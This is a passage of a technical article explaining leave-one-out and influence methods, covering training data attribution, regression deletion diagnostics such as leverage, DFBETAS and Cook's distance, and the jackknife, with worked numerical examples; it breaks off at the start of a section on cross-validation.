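# Leave-one-out and influence methods: measuring how one data point changes a model

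## What it means to measure the effect of one data point

Leave-one-out and influence methods measure how much a single data point changes a fitted model by comparing the fit with the point to the fit without it. Statisticians developed the idea for linear regression, where one badly recorded observation can tilt the whole line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the practice of deleting one case at a time to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 regression diagnostics. Many machine-learning researchers took up the subject after *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. They call it training data attribution and use it to find mislabelled examples, trace a model's output to its sources, and argue about what a contributor's data is worth.

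### Models, losses and training runs

A model here is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a house's floor area into a price, or a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two, and a large language model has billions. Fitting the model means picking a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and looking for parameters that make the average loss over the data small.

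The mean of a list of numbers is a fitted model with one parameter, $\theta$, which is the guess for every entry. The loss on an entry $x$ is the squared error $(x-\theta)^2$. For the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 6$. This follows from the gradient, the list of slopes of a loss with respect to each parameter. With one parameter, each entry has one slope, $2(\theta - x)$. At $\theta = 6$ the five slopes are 8, 4, 4, 2 and −18, which add up to zero. Without the 15 they add up to 18, so lowering $\theta$ reduces the loss until the slopes add up to zero again at $\theta = 3.75$.

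Nobody can solve for the best parameters of a large neural network in this way, so a training run adjusts them gradually. The computer starts from random parameters. It then computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. A number called the seed fixes the random starting values and the random order of the data, and two runs on identical data with different seeds usually produce different networks.

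### The leave-one-out effect

A change in the billionth parameter of a network means little to anyone. What one studies instead is a measurement: a single number about the model, such as a regression coefficient or the loss on one test example. The leave-one-out effect of a data point is the change in that number when one removes the point and fits the model again. If $m$ is the measurement, $\hat\theta$ the parameters fitted to all the data and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the parameters fitted without point $i$, the effect is

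$$\Delta_i = m(\hat\theta_{-i}) - m(\hat\theta).$$

For the mean, the effect has a short formula. The sum of $n$ numbers with mean $\bar x$ is $n\bar x$, so the mean without $x_i$ is $(n\bar x - x_i)/(n-1)$, and subtracting the old mean leaves

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\bar x - x_i}{n-1}.$$

Removing 15 from the list therefore changes the mean by (6 − 15)/4 = −2.25, from 6 to 3.75. The table shows how each of the five removals changes the mean and its squared error on a test value of 5, which is 1 before any removal.

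| Removed | New mean | Effect on the mean | Effect on the loss at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 6.5 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 6.25 | +0.25 | +0.5625 |
| 15 | 3.75 | −2.25 | +0.5625 |

The value 15 has by far the largest effect on the mean. It ties for the smallest effect on the loss, because the guess moves from 1 above the test value to 1.25 below it, which is hardly worse. Every number in the table is exact, so estimation error does not explain the disagreement between the columns. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found the same thing with a classifier for small pictures of clothing. They held the parameter changes fixed and switched only the measurement, from the loss on a test picture to the model's raw score for a class. This substantially changed the exact ranking of the training pictures, but switching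 to a quantity that always rises or falls in step with the loss left the ranking the same.

The sign of an effect is often confusing. This report subtracts the value before removal from the value after, so when the measurement is a loss, a positive effect means the point had been helping, because the model got worse without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use the opposite order, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use both. Koh and Liang's basic quantity describes giving a point more weight, which also flips the sign, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Under the Influence*. Comparing numbers from two papers therefore requires checking the order of subtraction first.

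The effect of adding a point is the value with the new point minus the value without it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls this "add-one-in". Adding a number $x$ to a list of $n$ numbers with mean $\bar x$ changes the mean by $(x-\bar x)/(n+1)$. Putting the 15 back among the other four raises the mean by 2.25, which undoes the removal. Adding a second 15 to the full list raises it by only 1.5. The effect of a point already in the data can therefore differ from the effect of adding another just like it, and a company deciding whether to buy more data of a certain kind wants to know the second effect.

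The unit of removal is also a choice. In a table of measurements, a data point is a row. In a language model's training data, it could be a sentence, a document or a fixed-length block of text. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that use units as small as single tokens (words or pieces of words) and as large as whole domains of text. Most studies use individual training examples.

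### In what sense the methods are non-parametric

The effect of −2.25 depends only on this list of five numbers and this way of fitting, not on whether the numbers came from a bell curve or any other probability distribution. Leave-one-out methods are non-parametric in that sense, even when the model has parameters, whether one, like the mean, or billions, like a large network. The definition also covers models with no fixed set of parameters. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, stores the training data and labels a new case by the stored cases most like it, so one can delete a stored case and label the new case again.

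Calling 15 an outlier, however, requires an assumption about the distribution. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that early statisticians assumed normally distributed data with one point's mean shifted, and concluded that the most likely outlier is the point farthest from the fitted line. If the odd point is instead assumed to have a larger variance, that rule can pick the wrong point. Efron and Gong (1983) wrote in their review of resampling methods that a parametric analysis can be far more efficient when its assumptions hold, but that those assumptions are often hard to justify, so it is reassuring to have a cruder answer that doesn't need them. The shortcuts that replace refitting also rely on assumptions, but mostly about the model, such as that the loss varies smoothly with the parameters.

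### Three questions that share a name

The question "What would happen without this point?" has one answer for the mean, because the same list always gives the same mean. For a neural network it becomes three questions, and papers on the subject do not always state which one they answer.

Koh and Liang ask how the best-fitting solution would change if a point were removed. Their $\hat\theta$ is the set of parameters with the lowest average loss, and they assume that the loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. Removing a point moves that minimum by a definite amount that doesn't depend on the random seed. Linear regression has a strictly convex loss except in degenerate cases, but a neural network's loss generally has many minima. Engineers also usually stop training before the parameters settle in any of them. One can still write a formula for how the minimum would move, but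 the trained network was probably never at a minimum.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks, which the dataset determines. The leave-one-out effect is then the difference between two averages over random seeds, one for models trained with the point and one for models trained without it. Comparing averages can miss a change in how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression example, they found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more.

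One way to measure a point's effect is to ask how this particular trained model would have differed without it. This means repeating the training run with the same starting values and the same order of data, leaving out only the point. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this single-model attribution in *MAGIC*. Reusing the seed may not preserve the order, since shuffling 999 examples with the seed used to shuffle 1,000 can produce a quite different order. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by keeping the point in its place and setting its weight in the loss to zero. Wang and colleagues delete it from the one batch in which it appeared and leave the other batches unchanged.

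A data point's average effect can differ from its effect on a particular model. Suppose that three seeds give test losses of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.47 with the point, and 0.52, 0.55 and 0.49 without it. Removing the point raises the average loss by 0.01, so the point helps a little on average. But with the second seed, the point raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.56, so a company that deployed that model would have a slightly worse one because of the point.

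Ilyas and Engstrom make the difference precise. Let $f$ be the measurement that a training run on some altered dataset would yield, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it made without training. Averaged over seeds, the squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The variance comes from the seeds alone, so the data cannot explain it. Fixing every random choice makes the variance zero, and a perfect prediction becomes possible in principle.

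Which of these effects to measure depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that people with a stake in a deployed model care about that model, and that an average over networks nobody deployed can hide a data point's effect on it. But an attacker who plants bad examples in a public dataset needs them to do damage on average because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd observe, he cannot know the victim's seed. The average also seems to be the better guide for choosing data for a model that does not exist yet.

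Sometimes a person's access to a model determines which effect they can measure. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, point out that many people who want to attribute a model's behaviour to its training data did not train the model and have only its finished parameters, so they cannot rerun or replay the training. Wei and colleagues propose that such users measure how sensitive the finished model is to a point, instead of trying to reconstruct what the point contributed during training.

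### The price of refitting, and three ways round it

We can apply the definition directly by fitting the model once on all the data, then once more for each point with that point left out. For $n$ points this takes $n+1$ fits, which is six for the list above and 1,001 for a regression on a thousand rows, which a laptop handles quickly. This works for any model we can fit. The fits are independent, so they can run in parallel, and if we store all the fitted models, we can take new measurements later without further training.

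For neural networks, retraining without each data point in turn becomes impractical. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences using fairly small language models, and brute force would have taken about 5 million training runs. Seeds increase the number further. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the usual estimate of the average effect, which repeats the training for each dataset under several seeds. Halving the noise in that estimate takes four times as many runs. Even a small experiment can require thousands of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used a training set of only 1,024 text sequences and removed just 50 of them, one at a time, to measure their effect on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019. With 50 seeds, each used for one full run and 50 runs with a sequence missing, the experiment took 2,550 training runs. Covering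 all 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken 51,250.

There are three ways to avoid refitting the model for every data point. The first is to use an exact formula that gives the effect of removing a point from quantities already computed in the original fit. For example, removing $x_i$ changes the mean by $(\bar x - x_i)/(n-1)$. Linear regression also has such a formula, and nearest-neighbour classifiers have a fast exact procedure, but most models have neither.

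When there is no formula for the effect, one can often estimate it with a derivative. The influence function is the rate at which the fitted model changes as the point's weight in the loss begins to fall. Extrapolating from this rate to full removal gives an influence score, an estimate of the effect of removing the point that requires no refitting. The estimate is more accurate when the model's response is closer to a straight line between full weight and none.

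The remaining option is to retrain, but only on a sample of datasets. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a scheme by Feldman and Zhang, who train a number of models on random subsets, each containing perhaps 70% of the data. They estimate a point's effect by comparing the average measurement for models trained with it to the average for models trained without it. Each model is used to estimate the effect of every point, so the scheme needs far fewer training runs than one per point. Datamodeling, a related approach summarised in *Concept Influence* (2026), fits a second, simpler model that predicts the measurement from which points are in the subset.

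Sampling subsets also slightly changes what is measured. Among all possible sets of three entries from the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15, those without 15 have an average mean of 3.75, and those with it have an average mean of 7.5. The estimated effect of removing 15 is therefore −3.75, compared with the true −2.25, because one entry in three carries more weight than one in five. With subsets of many thousands of examples, adding or removing one point hardly changes how a typical model behaves, and Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the difference in size as negligible at that scale.

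## Removing one observation from a linear regression

Linear regression has an exact formula for removing any one observation, so a single fit to all the data also gives every leave-one-out fit. The formula uses each observation's residual and leverage. The residual is the observed response minus the fitted value, which is the height of the line at that point. The leverage, from 0 to 1, measures how much the fitted value changes when the observation's own response changes.

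Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals, fits the line $\hat y = 1.4 + 0.4x$ to five observations with $x$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and $y$ = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first four points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, so the last point alone lowers the slope from 1 to 0.4. Yet the residual at $x = 10$ is only −0.4, while the residual at $x = 4$ is 1.0, the largest of the five. Someone checking the residuals for a problem point would pick the one at $x = 4$, but removing it leaves the slope at exactly 0.4.

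### Leverage and the hat matrix

Put the data in a matrix $X$ with one row per observation and one column per coefficient, including a column of ones for the intercept. Let $p$ be the number of coefficients, which is 2 for a line. The least-squares coefficients are $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, so the fitted values are

$$\hat y = X\hat\beta = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the statistician John Tukey with the name "hat matrix", since $H$ turns $y$ into $\hat y$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which fitted value $i$ rises when response $j$ rises by one. The leverage of observation $i$ is the diagonal entry, $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where $x_i$ is the observation's row of $X$ written as a column. For a straight line it simplifies to

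$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)^2}.$$

In the example, $\bar x = 4$ and the sum in the denominator is 50, so the leverage at $x = 10$ is 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. If the response there were 6 instead of 5, the fitted value would rise from 5.4 to 6.32. At $x = 4$, the mean of the predictor, the leverage is 0.2.

Refitting the regression to its own fitted values returns the same values, so applying $H$ twice has the same effect as applying it once. Since $H$ is also symmetric, each $h_i$ equals the sum of the squares of the entries in its row. That sum includes $h_i^2$, so $h_i \ge h_i^2$, which means $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$.

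$H$ does not depend on the responses. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) points out that the leverages would be the same whether one regressed economic mobility or sightings of Bigfoot on the same predictors. A point with high leverage can therefore have a large effect on the fit, but it may not. If the response at $x = 10$ had been 10, the point's leverage would still be 0.92, but removing it would not change the fitted line, because all five points would lie on that line.

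A plot shows which points have high leverage when there is one predictor, but it may not when there are several. Hoaglin and Welsch regressed the strength of ten wooden beams on specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 had the highest leverage, 0.604, although it was not extreme on either predictor. It combined a low specific gravity with a low moisture content, while the lighter beams in the sample were generally moist.

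### From one fit to every deletion

Suppose we delete observation $i$, fit the line to the rest, and read off the prediction $\hat y_{(i)}$ at $x_i$. Now put the observation back, but with its response changed to exactly $\hat y_{(i)}$. A point that already lies on the line doesn't move it, so the fit to all $n$ points is now the leave-one-out fit. Compared with the original data, only one response has changed, from $y_i$ to $\hat y_{(i)}$, and the leverage gives the resulting change in the fitted value:

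$$\hat y_{(i)} - \hat y_i = h_i\,(\hat y_{(i)} - y_i).$$

Writing $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$ for the ordinary residual and rearranging gives

$$y_i - \hat y_{(i)} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The left side is the deleted residual, the error in predicting an observation from a fit that excludes it. At $x = 10$ it is −0.4/0.08 = −5, because the line through the other four points predicts 10 and the response is 5. At $x = 4$ it is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The sum of the squared deleted residuals measures how well the model predicts.

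The change in the coefficients takes a little more algebra. Write $A$ for $X^\top X$. Deleting row $i$ subtracts $x_i x_i^\top$ from $A$ and $x_i y_i$ from $X^\top y$. The matrix $x_i x_i^\top$ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse after such a change:

$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1-h_i}.$$

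Multiplying this by $X^\top y - x_i y_i$ gives the new coefficients,

$$\hat\beta_{-i} = \hat\beta - A^{-1}x_i\,y_i + A^{-1}x_i\,\frac{\hat y_i - h_i y_i}{1-h_i},$$

and collecting the terms in $A^{-1}x_i$ leaves

$$\hat\beta_{-i} - \hat\beta = -A^{-1}x_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is the leave-one-out effect on all the coefficients. For the slope of a line, $A^{-1}x_i$ becomes $(x_i-\bar x)/\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2$. Removing the point at $x = 10$ therefore changes the slope by −(6/50) × (−5) = +0.6, from 0.4 to 1. At $x = 4$, $x_i - \bar x$ is zero, so removing the point doesn't change the slope, however large the residual. It lowers the whole line by 0.25. If the model has only an intercept, every leverage is $1/n$ and the formula reduces to the one for removing a number from a mean.

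| $x$ | $y$ | Residual | Leverage | Deleted residual | Slope without the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.38 | −1.29 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.4 | 0.92 | −5.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is undefined when an observation's leverage is exactly 1. The fit then passes through the observation whatever its response, and the remaining rows cannot determine all the coefficients. This can happen when a model has a separate coefficient for each country and one country appears only once. Otherwise the extra work is small. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, computed all their deletion measures in less than twice the computer time of the regression alone.

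### What the standard measures measure

A slope change of 0.6 may be large or trivial, depending on the units and on how uncertain the slope was. The standard measures therefore divide the effect of a deletion by an estimate of random error. Welsch and Kuh defined two of them, DFBETAS and DFFITS, in their 1977 working paper, though people often credit both to *Regression Diagnostics*, a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch.

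DFBETA is the change in one coefficient when one observation goes. Welsch and Kuh subtract the new value from the old, so its sign is the opposite of the leave-one-out effect: −0.6 for the slope at $x = 10$. DFBETAS, with a final S for "scaled", divides this by the coefficient's standard error, which is the typical size of its random error:

$$\text{DFBETAS}_{ij} = \frac{\hat\beta_j - \hat\beta_{j,-i}}{s_{-i}\sqrt{(A^{-1})_{jj}}}.$$

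Here $s_{-i}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the errors in the fit without observation $i$. There is one DFBETAS value for each pair of observation and coefficient, so a regression with 506 observations and 14 coefficients has 7,084 of them.

DFFIT is the change in the observation's own fitted value, $h_i e_i/(1-h_i)$. The fitted value at $x = 10$ moves by 4.6, from 5.4 to 10, and the one at $x = 4$ moves by 0.25. Dividing by the standard error of the fitted value gives

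$$\text{DFFITS}_i = t_i\sqrt{\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s_{-i}\sqrt{1-h_i}}.$$

The externally studentized residual, $t_i$, measures how surprising a response is given the other observations. The factor $\sqrt{1-h_i}$ corrects for leverage, since high-leverage points pull the line towards themselves and tend to have small residuals. The internally studentized residual, $r_i$, replaces $s_{-i}$ with $s$, the estimate from all the data.

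Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted one number for the effect on all the coefficients together. Cook's distance is the sum of the squared changes in all $n$ fitted values, divided by $p s^2$:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_k (\hat y_k - \hat y_{k,-i})^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{r_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

In the example, the squared residuals add up to 2, so $s^2$ = 2/(5 − 2) = 2/3 and the denominator of Cook's distance is 4/3. Removing the point at $x = 10$ changes the five fitted values by −0.8, −0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 4.6. The squares of these changes add up to 23, so Cook's distance is 23/(4/3) = 17.25. Removing the point at $x = 4$ lowers every fitted value by 0.25, so its Cook's distance is 0.3125/(4/3), or about 0.23. The point at $x = 10$ has a smaller residual than the point at $x = 4$, but its Cook's distance is more than seventy times as large.

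In real data, the observation with the largest residual may not be the most influential. Beam 4 had a residual of −0.167, and removing it changed each coefficient by about one standard error. Beam 6 had the largest residual of the ten, 0.450, but its leverage was only 0.148, and removing it changed the coefficients by 0.3 to 0.4 standard errors. Cook examined a regression of US employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The largest studentized residual was in 1956 and the highest leverage was in 1962, but the most influential year was 1951, which was moderately high on both measures.

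Combining the residual and the leverage into one distance also loses information. Cook gives four hypothetical observations that have the same distance, even though their studentized residuals rise from 1 to 5.2 as their leverages fall from 0.9 to 0.25. The ones with large residuals might have bad response values, while the others might just have unusual predictors. Cook suggested printing the components beside the distance, and Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to inspect leverages and studentized residuals separately. In *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression* (1986), Chatterjee and Hadi complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of such measures and concluded that three of them, along with some graphs, were enough.

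### Where the cut-offs come from

The table applies one common cut-off for each measure to the two points compared above. For the studentized residual, the cut-off is significance at the 10% level, as Hoaglin and Welsch suggested.

| Measure | Usual cut-off | Cut-off in the example | At $x = 4$ | At $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | $2p/n$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Externally studentized residual | 10% level of a $t$ distribution | 2.92 | 1.83 | infinite |
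| DFBETAS for the slope | $2/\sqrt n$ | 0.89 | 0 | infinite |
| DFFITS | $2\sqrt{p/n}$ | 1.26 | 0.91 | infinite |
| Cook's distance | median of an $F$ distribution | 0.88 | 0.23 | 17.25 |

The infinite values arise because the other four points lie exactly on a line, which makes $s_{-i}$ zero. Cook's distance stays finite because it uses $s$, which the last point has inflated. The internally studentized residual at $x = 10$ is −1.73, which looks harmless but is the largest magnitude possible with five points and two coefficients.

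The leverage rule flags observations whose leverage is more than twice the average. Hoaglin and Welsch proposed it from experience. Welsch and Kuh partly justified it by noting that if the predictors are normally distributed, about 95% of leverages should fall below roughly $2p/n$ in data of moderate size. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, derived the DFFITS rule from a perfectly balanced design, in which every leverage is $p/n$. DFFITS is then about $\sqrt{p/n}$ times the studentized residual, so the cut-off depends on how large a studentized residual one is willing to ignore. A limit of 2 gives the usual cut-off of $2\sqrt{p/n}$, but Welsch used a higher limit of 2.58.

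SAS's *The REG Procedure* attributes two cut-offs for DFBETAS to Belsley, Kuh and Welsch: a general one of 2 and a size-adjusted one of $2/\sqrt n$. University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* explains that the adjustment is made because one point normally has less influence in a sample of 1,000 than in a sample of 100. It also warns that no cut-off is perfect.

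Cook used confidence regions to interpret his distance. A 50% confidence region is a set of coefficient values built by a method that captures the true values half the time, if the errors are normal. The $F$ distribution with $p$ and $n-p$ degrees of freedom converts a distance into the confidence level of the region whose edge the coefficients reach after the deletion. Cook thought a move to the edge of the 50% region might be cause for concern, and ideally wanted every deletion to keep the coefficients well within the 10% region. Removing the point at $x = 10$ moves them to the edge of about the 98% region. Removing the one at $x = 4$ moves them to the edge of about the 20% region, which is still outside Cook's ideal, as can happen even with an ordinary point when there are so few observations.

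Some analysts use a much lower cut-off for Cook's distance, $4/(n-k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of predictors. *Regression and DFBETAS* (2023) lists it among the common rules. For a line fitted to 1,000 observations, it is 0.004, while the edge of Cook's 50% region is about 0.69. The lower cut-off seems to be for finding points that are influential compared with the rest of the dataset, and Cook's limit for finding points that could change the conclusion on their own. Because the lower cut-off shrinks as the dataset grows, it will flag some points in almost any large dataset.

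In Welsch's analysis of house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, 22 tracts exceeded a size-adjusted DFBETAS cut-off of 0.12 for the coefficient on air pollution. The largest value was 0.38, so deleting any single tract would have moved the coefficient by less than half a standard error. For the coefficient on crime, 14 tracts exceeded the cut-off, and one of them had a value of 1.59.

Unlike the deletion formula, the $t$ and $F$ cut-offs assume that the errors are normal. Testing every observation also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a sound dataset of 1,000 rows should yield about 50 significant studentized residuals. Carnegie Mellon University suggests dividing the level by the number of observations to allow for this. The cut-offs can also miss influential points, because these can hide one another, so neither a flag nor its absence is conclusive.

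### What to do with a flagged point

A flag is a reason to examine an observation, and Hoaglin and Welsch warn against automatically discarding flagged data. The most influential point may also be the most informative. For a given amount of noise, the variance of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to $\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2$. This sum is 50 for the five points and 5 without the last one, so if the point at $x = 10$ is sound, deleting it makes the variance of the slope ten times as large. In Welsch and Kuh's study of savings rates in fifty countries, removing Libya raised the standard error of one coefficient by nearly 85%. The United States had high leverage in the same data, but removing it barely changed the coefficients, so its presence was neutral or even helpful.

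The first step is to check whether the observation was recorded correctly. Japan also stood out in the savings data, with high leverage and a large effect on the coefficients. The researcher who had collected the data later told Welsch and Kuh that Japan's entry contained an error, and that the corrected figures looked more like those of other countries. If an entry is plainly wrong and nobody can correct it, deleting it is reasonable. Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of a patient with a recorded blood pressure of zero. It also accepts deletion when an observation belongs to a different population, such as a burn patient in a study of a cancer drug. The case for deletion is much weaker when the only reason is that the model would fit better without the point.

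If the record is correct, or nobody can check it, the analyst can report the fit both with and without the point. In the five-point example, the analyst would report slopes of 0.4 and 1 and state that the difference comes from one observation. In the Boston data, Welsch removed five influential tracts and found that the crime coefficient grew by about 60% in size, from −0.0119 to −0.0191, while the pollution coefficient hardly changed. The original study was about the value of clean air, so a reader would want to know both results. Reporting both fits also guards against removing points simply because the summary statistics improve, a misuse that worried Welsch and Kuh.

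A point can stand out because the model is wrong. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, a straight line was fitted to data generated from a curve, and the points at the far end looked like outliers even though they followed the curve. Another of the university's examples is a regression of economic mobility on commuting times in 729 US communities. Seven of the ten largest Cook's distances belonged to places in the Dakotas and the other three to places in Alaska. This pattern suggests that the model omits a regional factor, and deleting the ten communities would hide the omission.

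An analyst can also keep the point and change the fitting method. Huber's robust regression, a common choice, penalises large residuals less heavily than least squares does, but it does little about leverage. In the five-point example, the last point's residual gives no reason to reduce its weight, since the residuals at $x = 1$ and $x = 4$ are both larger. Welsch found that the most influential Boston tract still had a DFFITS of 1.20 after a Huber fit, down from 1.66. When he then gave each tract a weight that fell as its DFFITS rose above a limit, that tract's DFFITS dropped to 0.13.

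None of these remedies can show why the response at $x = 10$ is 5. Someone may have typed 5 instead of 10, or the relationship may level off beyond $x = 4$. A new observation at $x = 7$ would help distinguish between these explanations. A response near 7 would suggest that the old record is wrong, and one near 4.5 that the record is right and the straight line is the wrong model.

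## Using all the leave-one-out fits together: the jackknife and cross-validation

If deleting single observations changes an estimate a lot, another sample from the same population would probably have given a rather different estimate. The jackknife uses the $n$ leave-one-out results to calculate a standard error and to estimate bias, the average error over repeated samples. Cross-validation uses the same fits to estimate how well a model predicts new data.

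### The jackknife

Maurice Quenouille invented the jackknife in 1949 to correct bias in small samples and refined it in 1956, according to lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis. In 1958 John Tukey showed that the same refits also give a standard error. Chambers (2011) writes in *Jackknife Estimation of Stationary Autoregressive Models* that Tukey named the method after a Boy Scout's knife, a crude tool useful in any emergency.

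If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the $n$ leave-one-out estimates $\hat\theta_{-i}$, the jackknife formulas are

$$\widehat{\text{bias}} = (n-1)(\bar\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad \widehat{\text{se}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i(\hat\theta_{-i}-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

The bias estimate is therefore $n-1$ times the average leave-one-out effect, and the standard error measures how widely the effects spread.

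For the list 2, 4, 4, 5, 15, the leave-one-out means are 7, 6.5, 6.5, 6.25 and 3.75. Their average is 6, and their squared distances from it add up to 6.625. Multiplying by $(n-1)/n = 4/5$ gives 5.3, so the standard error is √5.3, or about 2.30. The textbook formula for the standard error of a mean gives the same number, since the sample variance is 26.5 and 26.5/5 = 5.3. The factor $(n-1)/n$ is larger than the $1/n$ of an ordinary average to make up for how close together the leave-one-out means lie. They share most of their data, so each one differs from the full mean by only $1/(n-1)$ of the deleted value's distance from it.

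Tukey's version uses pseudo-values, $n\hat\theta-(n-1)\hat\theta_{-i}$. For a mean, these are the original data. For example, if five points have a mean of 6 and removing one raises the mean to 7, the pseudo-value for that point is 5 × 6 − 4 × 7 = 2, which is its original value. For other statistics, Tukey proposed treating the pseudo-values as if they were $n$ independent observations and computing a standard error and a $t$ interval from them in the usual way.

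The jackknife is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no simple formula. Montana State University's *Resampling Methods* applies it to the correlation between average admission-test scores and average grades at 15 American law schools. The correlation is 0.776 and its jackknife standard error is 0.143.

The mean has no bias to correct, but the variance does if one divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$. Dividing by $n$ gives 21.2 for the five numbers. The average of the five leave-one-out values is 19.875, so the estimated bias is 4 × (19.875 − 21.2) = −5.3. Subtracting this bias gives 26.5, exactly the usual unbiased variance. The correction works because many biases are roughly $a/n$ for some constant $a$. Deleting a point changes the bias to $a/(n-1)$, and multiplying the difference between these two biases by $n-1$ recovers $a/n$.

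After correction, most statistics still have a bias of order $1/n^2$. Chambers warns that removing bias can increase the overall error, because the corrected estimate may vary more. The standard method also doesn't suit time series, because deleting a single observation breaks up the sequence. Analysts instead refit the model to unbroken blocks of the series and combine the results with different weights.

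### Why it fails for the median

Both formulas assume that the estimate responds smoothly to changes in the data, but the median doesn't respond smoothly. In another example from Montana State University, the two middle values of a list of twenty are 0.69 and 0.72. Deleting any of the ten lower values makes the median 0.72, and deleting any of the ten higher ones makes it 0.69, so the twenty refits give only two different answers.

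The jackknife standard error of the median then depends only on the gap between the two middle values. That standard error is 0.065 here. Changing only the 0.72 to 0.82 would raise it to 0.28, more than four times as large.

The jackknife estimate of the sample median's variance stays unreliable even in large samples. University of Toronto's *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median* shows that, as $n$ grows, the ratio of the estimate to the true variance behaves like $W^2$, where $W$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, instead of settling at 1. In large samples, the estimate is therefore too small about 63% of the time and sometimes far too large. In 10,000 simulated samples of 50 observations, 95% confidence intervals based on the estimate contained the true median only about 70% of the time.

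One remedy is to delete $d$ points at a time. If $N$ is the number of ways to choose them, the standard error becomes

$$\widehat{\text{se}}_d = \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,N}\sum_S(\hat\theta_{-S}-\bar\theta)^2},$$

where $S$ runs over the possible deleted sets and $\bar\theta$ is now the average over those sets. Shao and Wu (1989), in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation*, proved that this works for the median if $d$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$ while the number of points left also keeps growing. Deleting several points can move the median past several of its neighbours, so the result no longer depends on a single gap. For the list of twenty, there are 15,504 ways to delete five values, and the resulting medians range from 0.61 to 1.13. The standard error is 0.18, and changing the 0.72 to 0.82 raises it only to 0.19.

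The bootstrap is another remedy. It draws $n$ values from the data at random with replacement and recomputes the estimate. The spread of the estimate over many such samples is the bootstrap standard error. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the method and showed that the jackknife is a linear approximation to it. A bootstrap sample may contain a given point more than once or not at all. The jackknife uses only the datasets with one point missing and, in effect, extrapolates linearly from them to the other possible bootstrap samples.

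The straight-line approximation is exact for the mean. The bootstrap variance of the five-number mean is 4.24, and the jackknife's 5.3 is that figure multiplied by 5/4. The median moves in jumps, so a straight line describes it badly, but the bootstrap still estimates its variance correctly in large samples. The bootstrap also did fairly well in Efron's 200 simulated samples of 13 observations, where its estimate of the median's typical error averaged about 6% too high.

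Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, changed the jackknife by reducing each point's weight very slightly instead of deleting the point.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation and PRESS

A model usually fits its own training data better than it predicts new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation corrects for this by testing each fit on the one point it has not seen. If $\hat y_{(i)}$ is the prediction for point $i$ from the fit without it, and $\phi$ measures the error of a prediction, the estimate is

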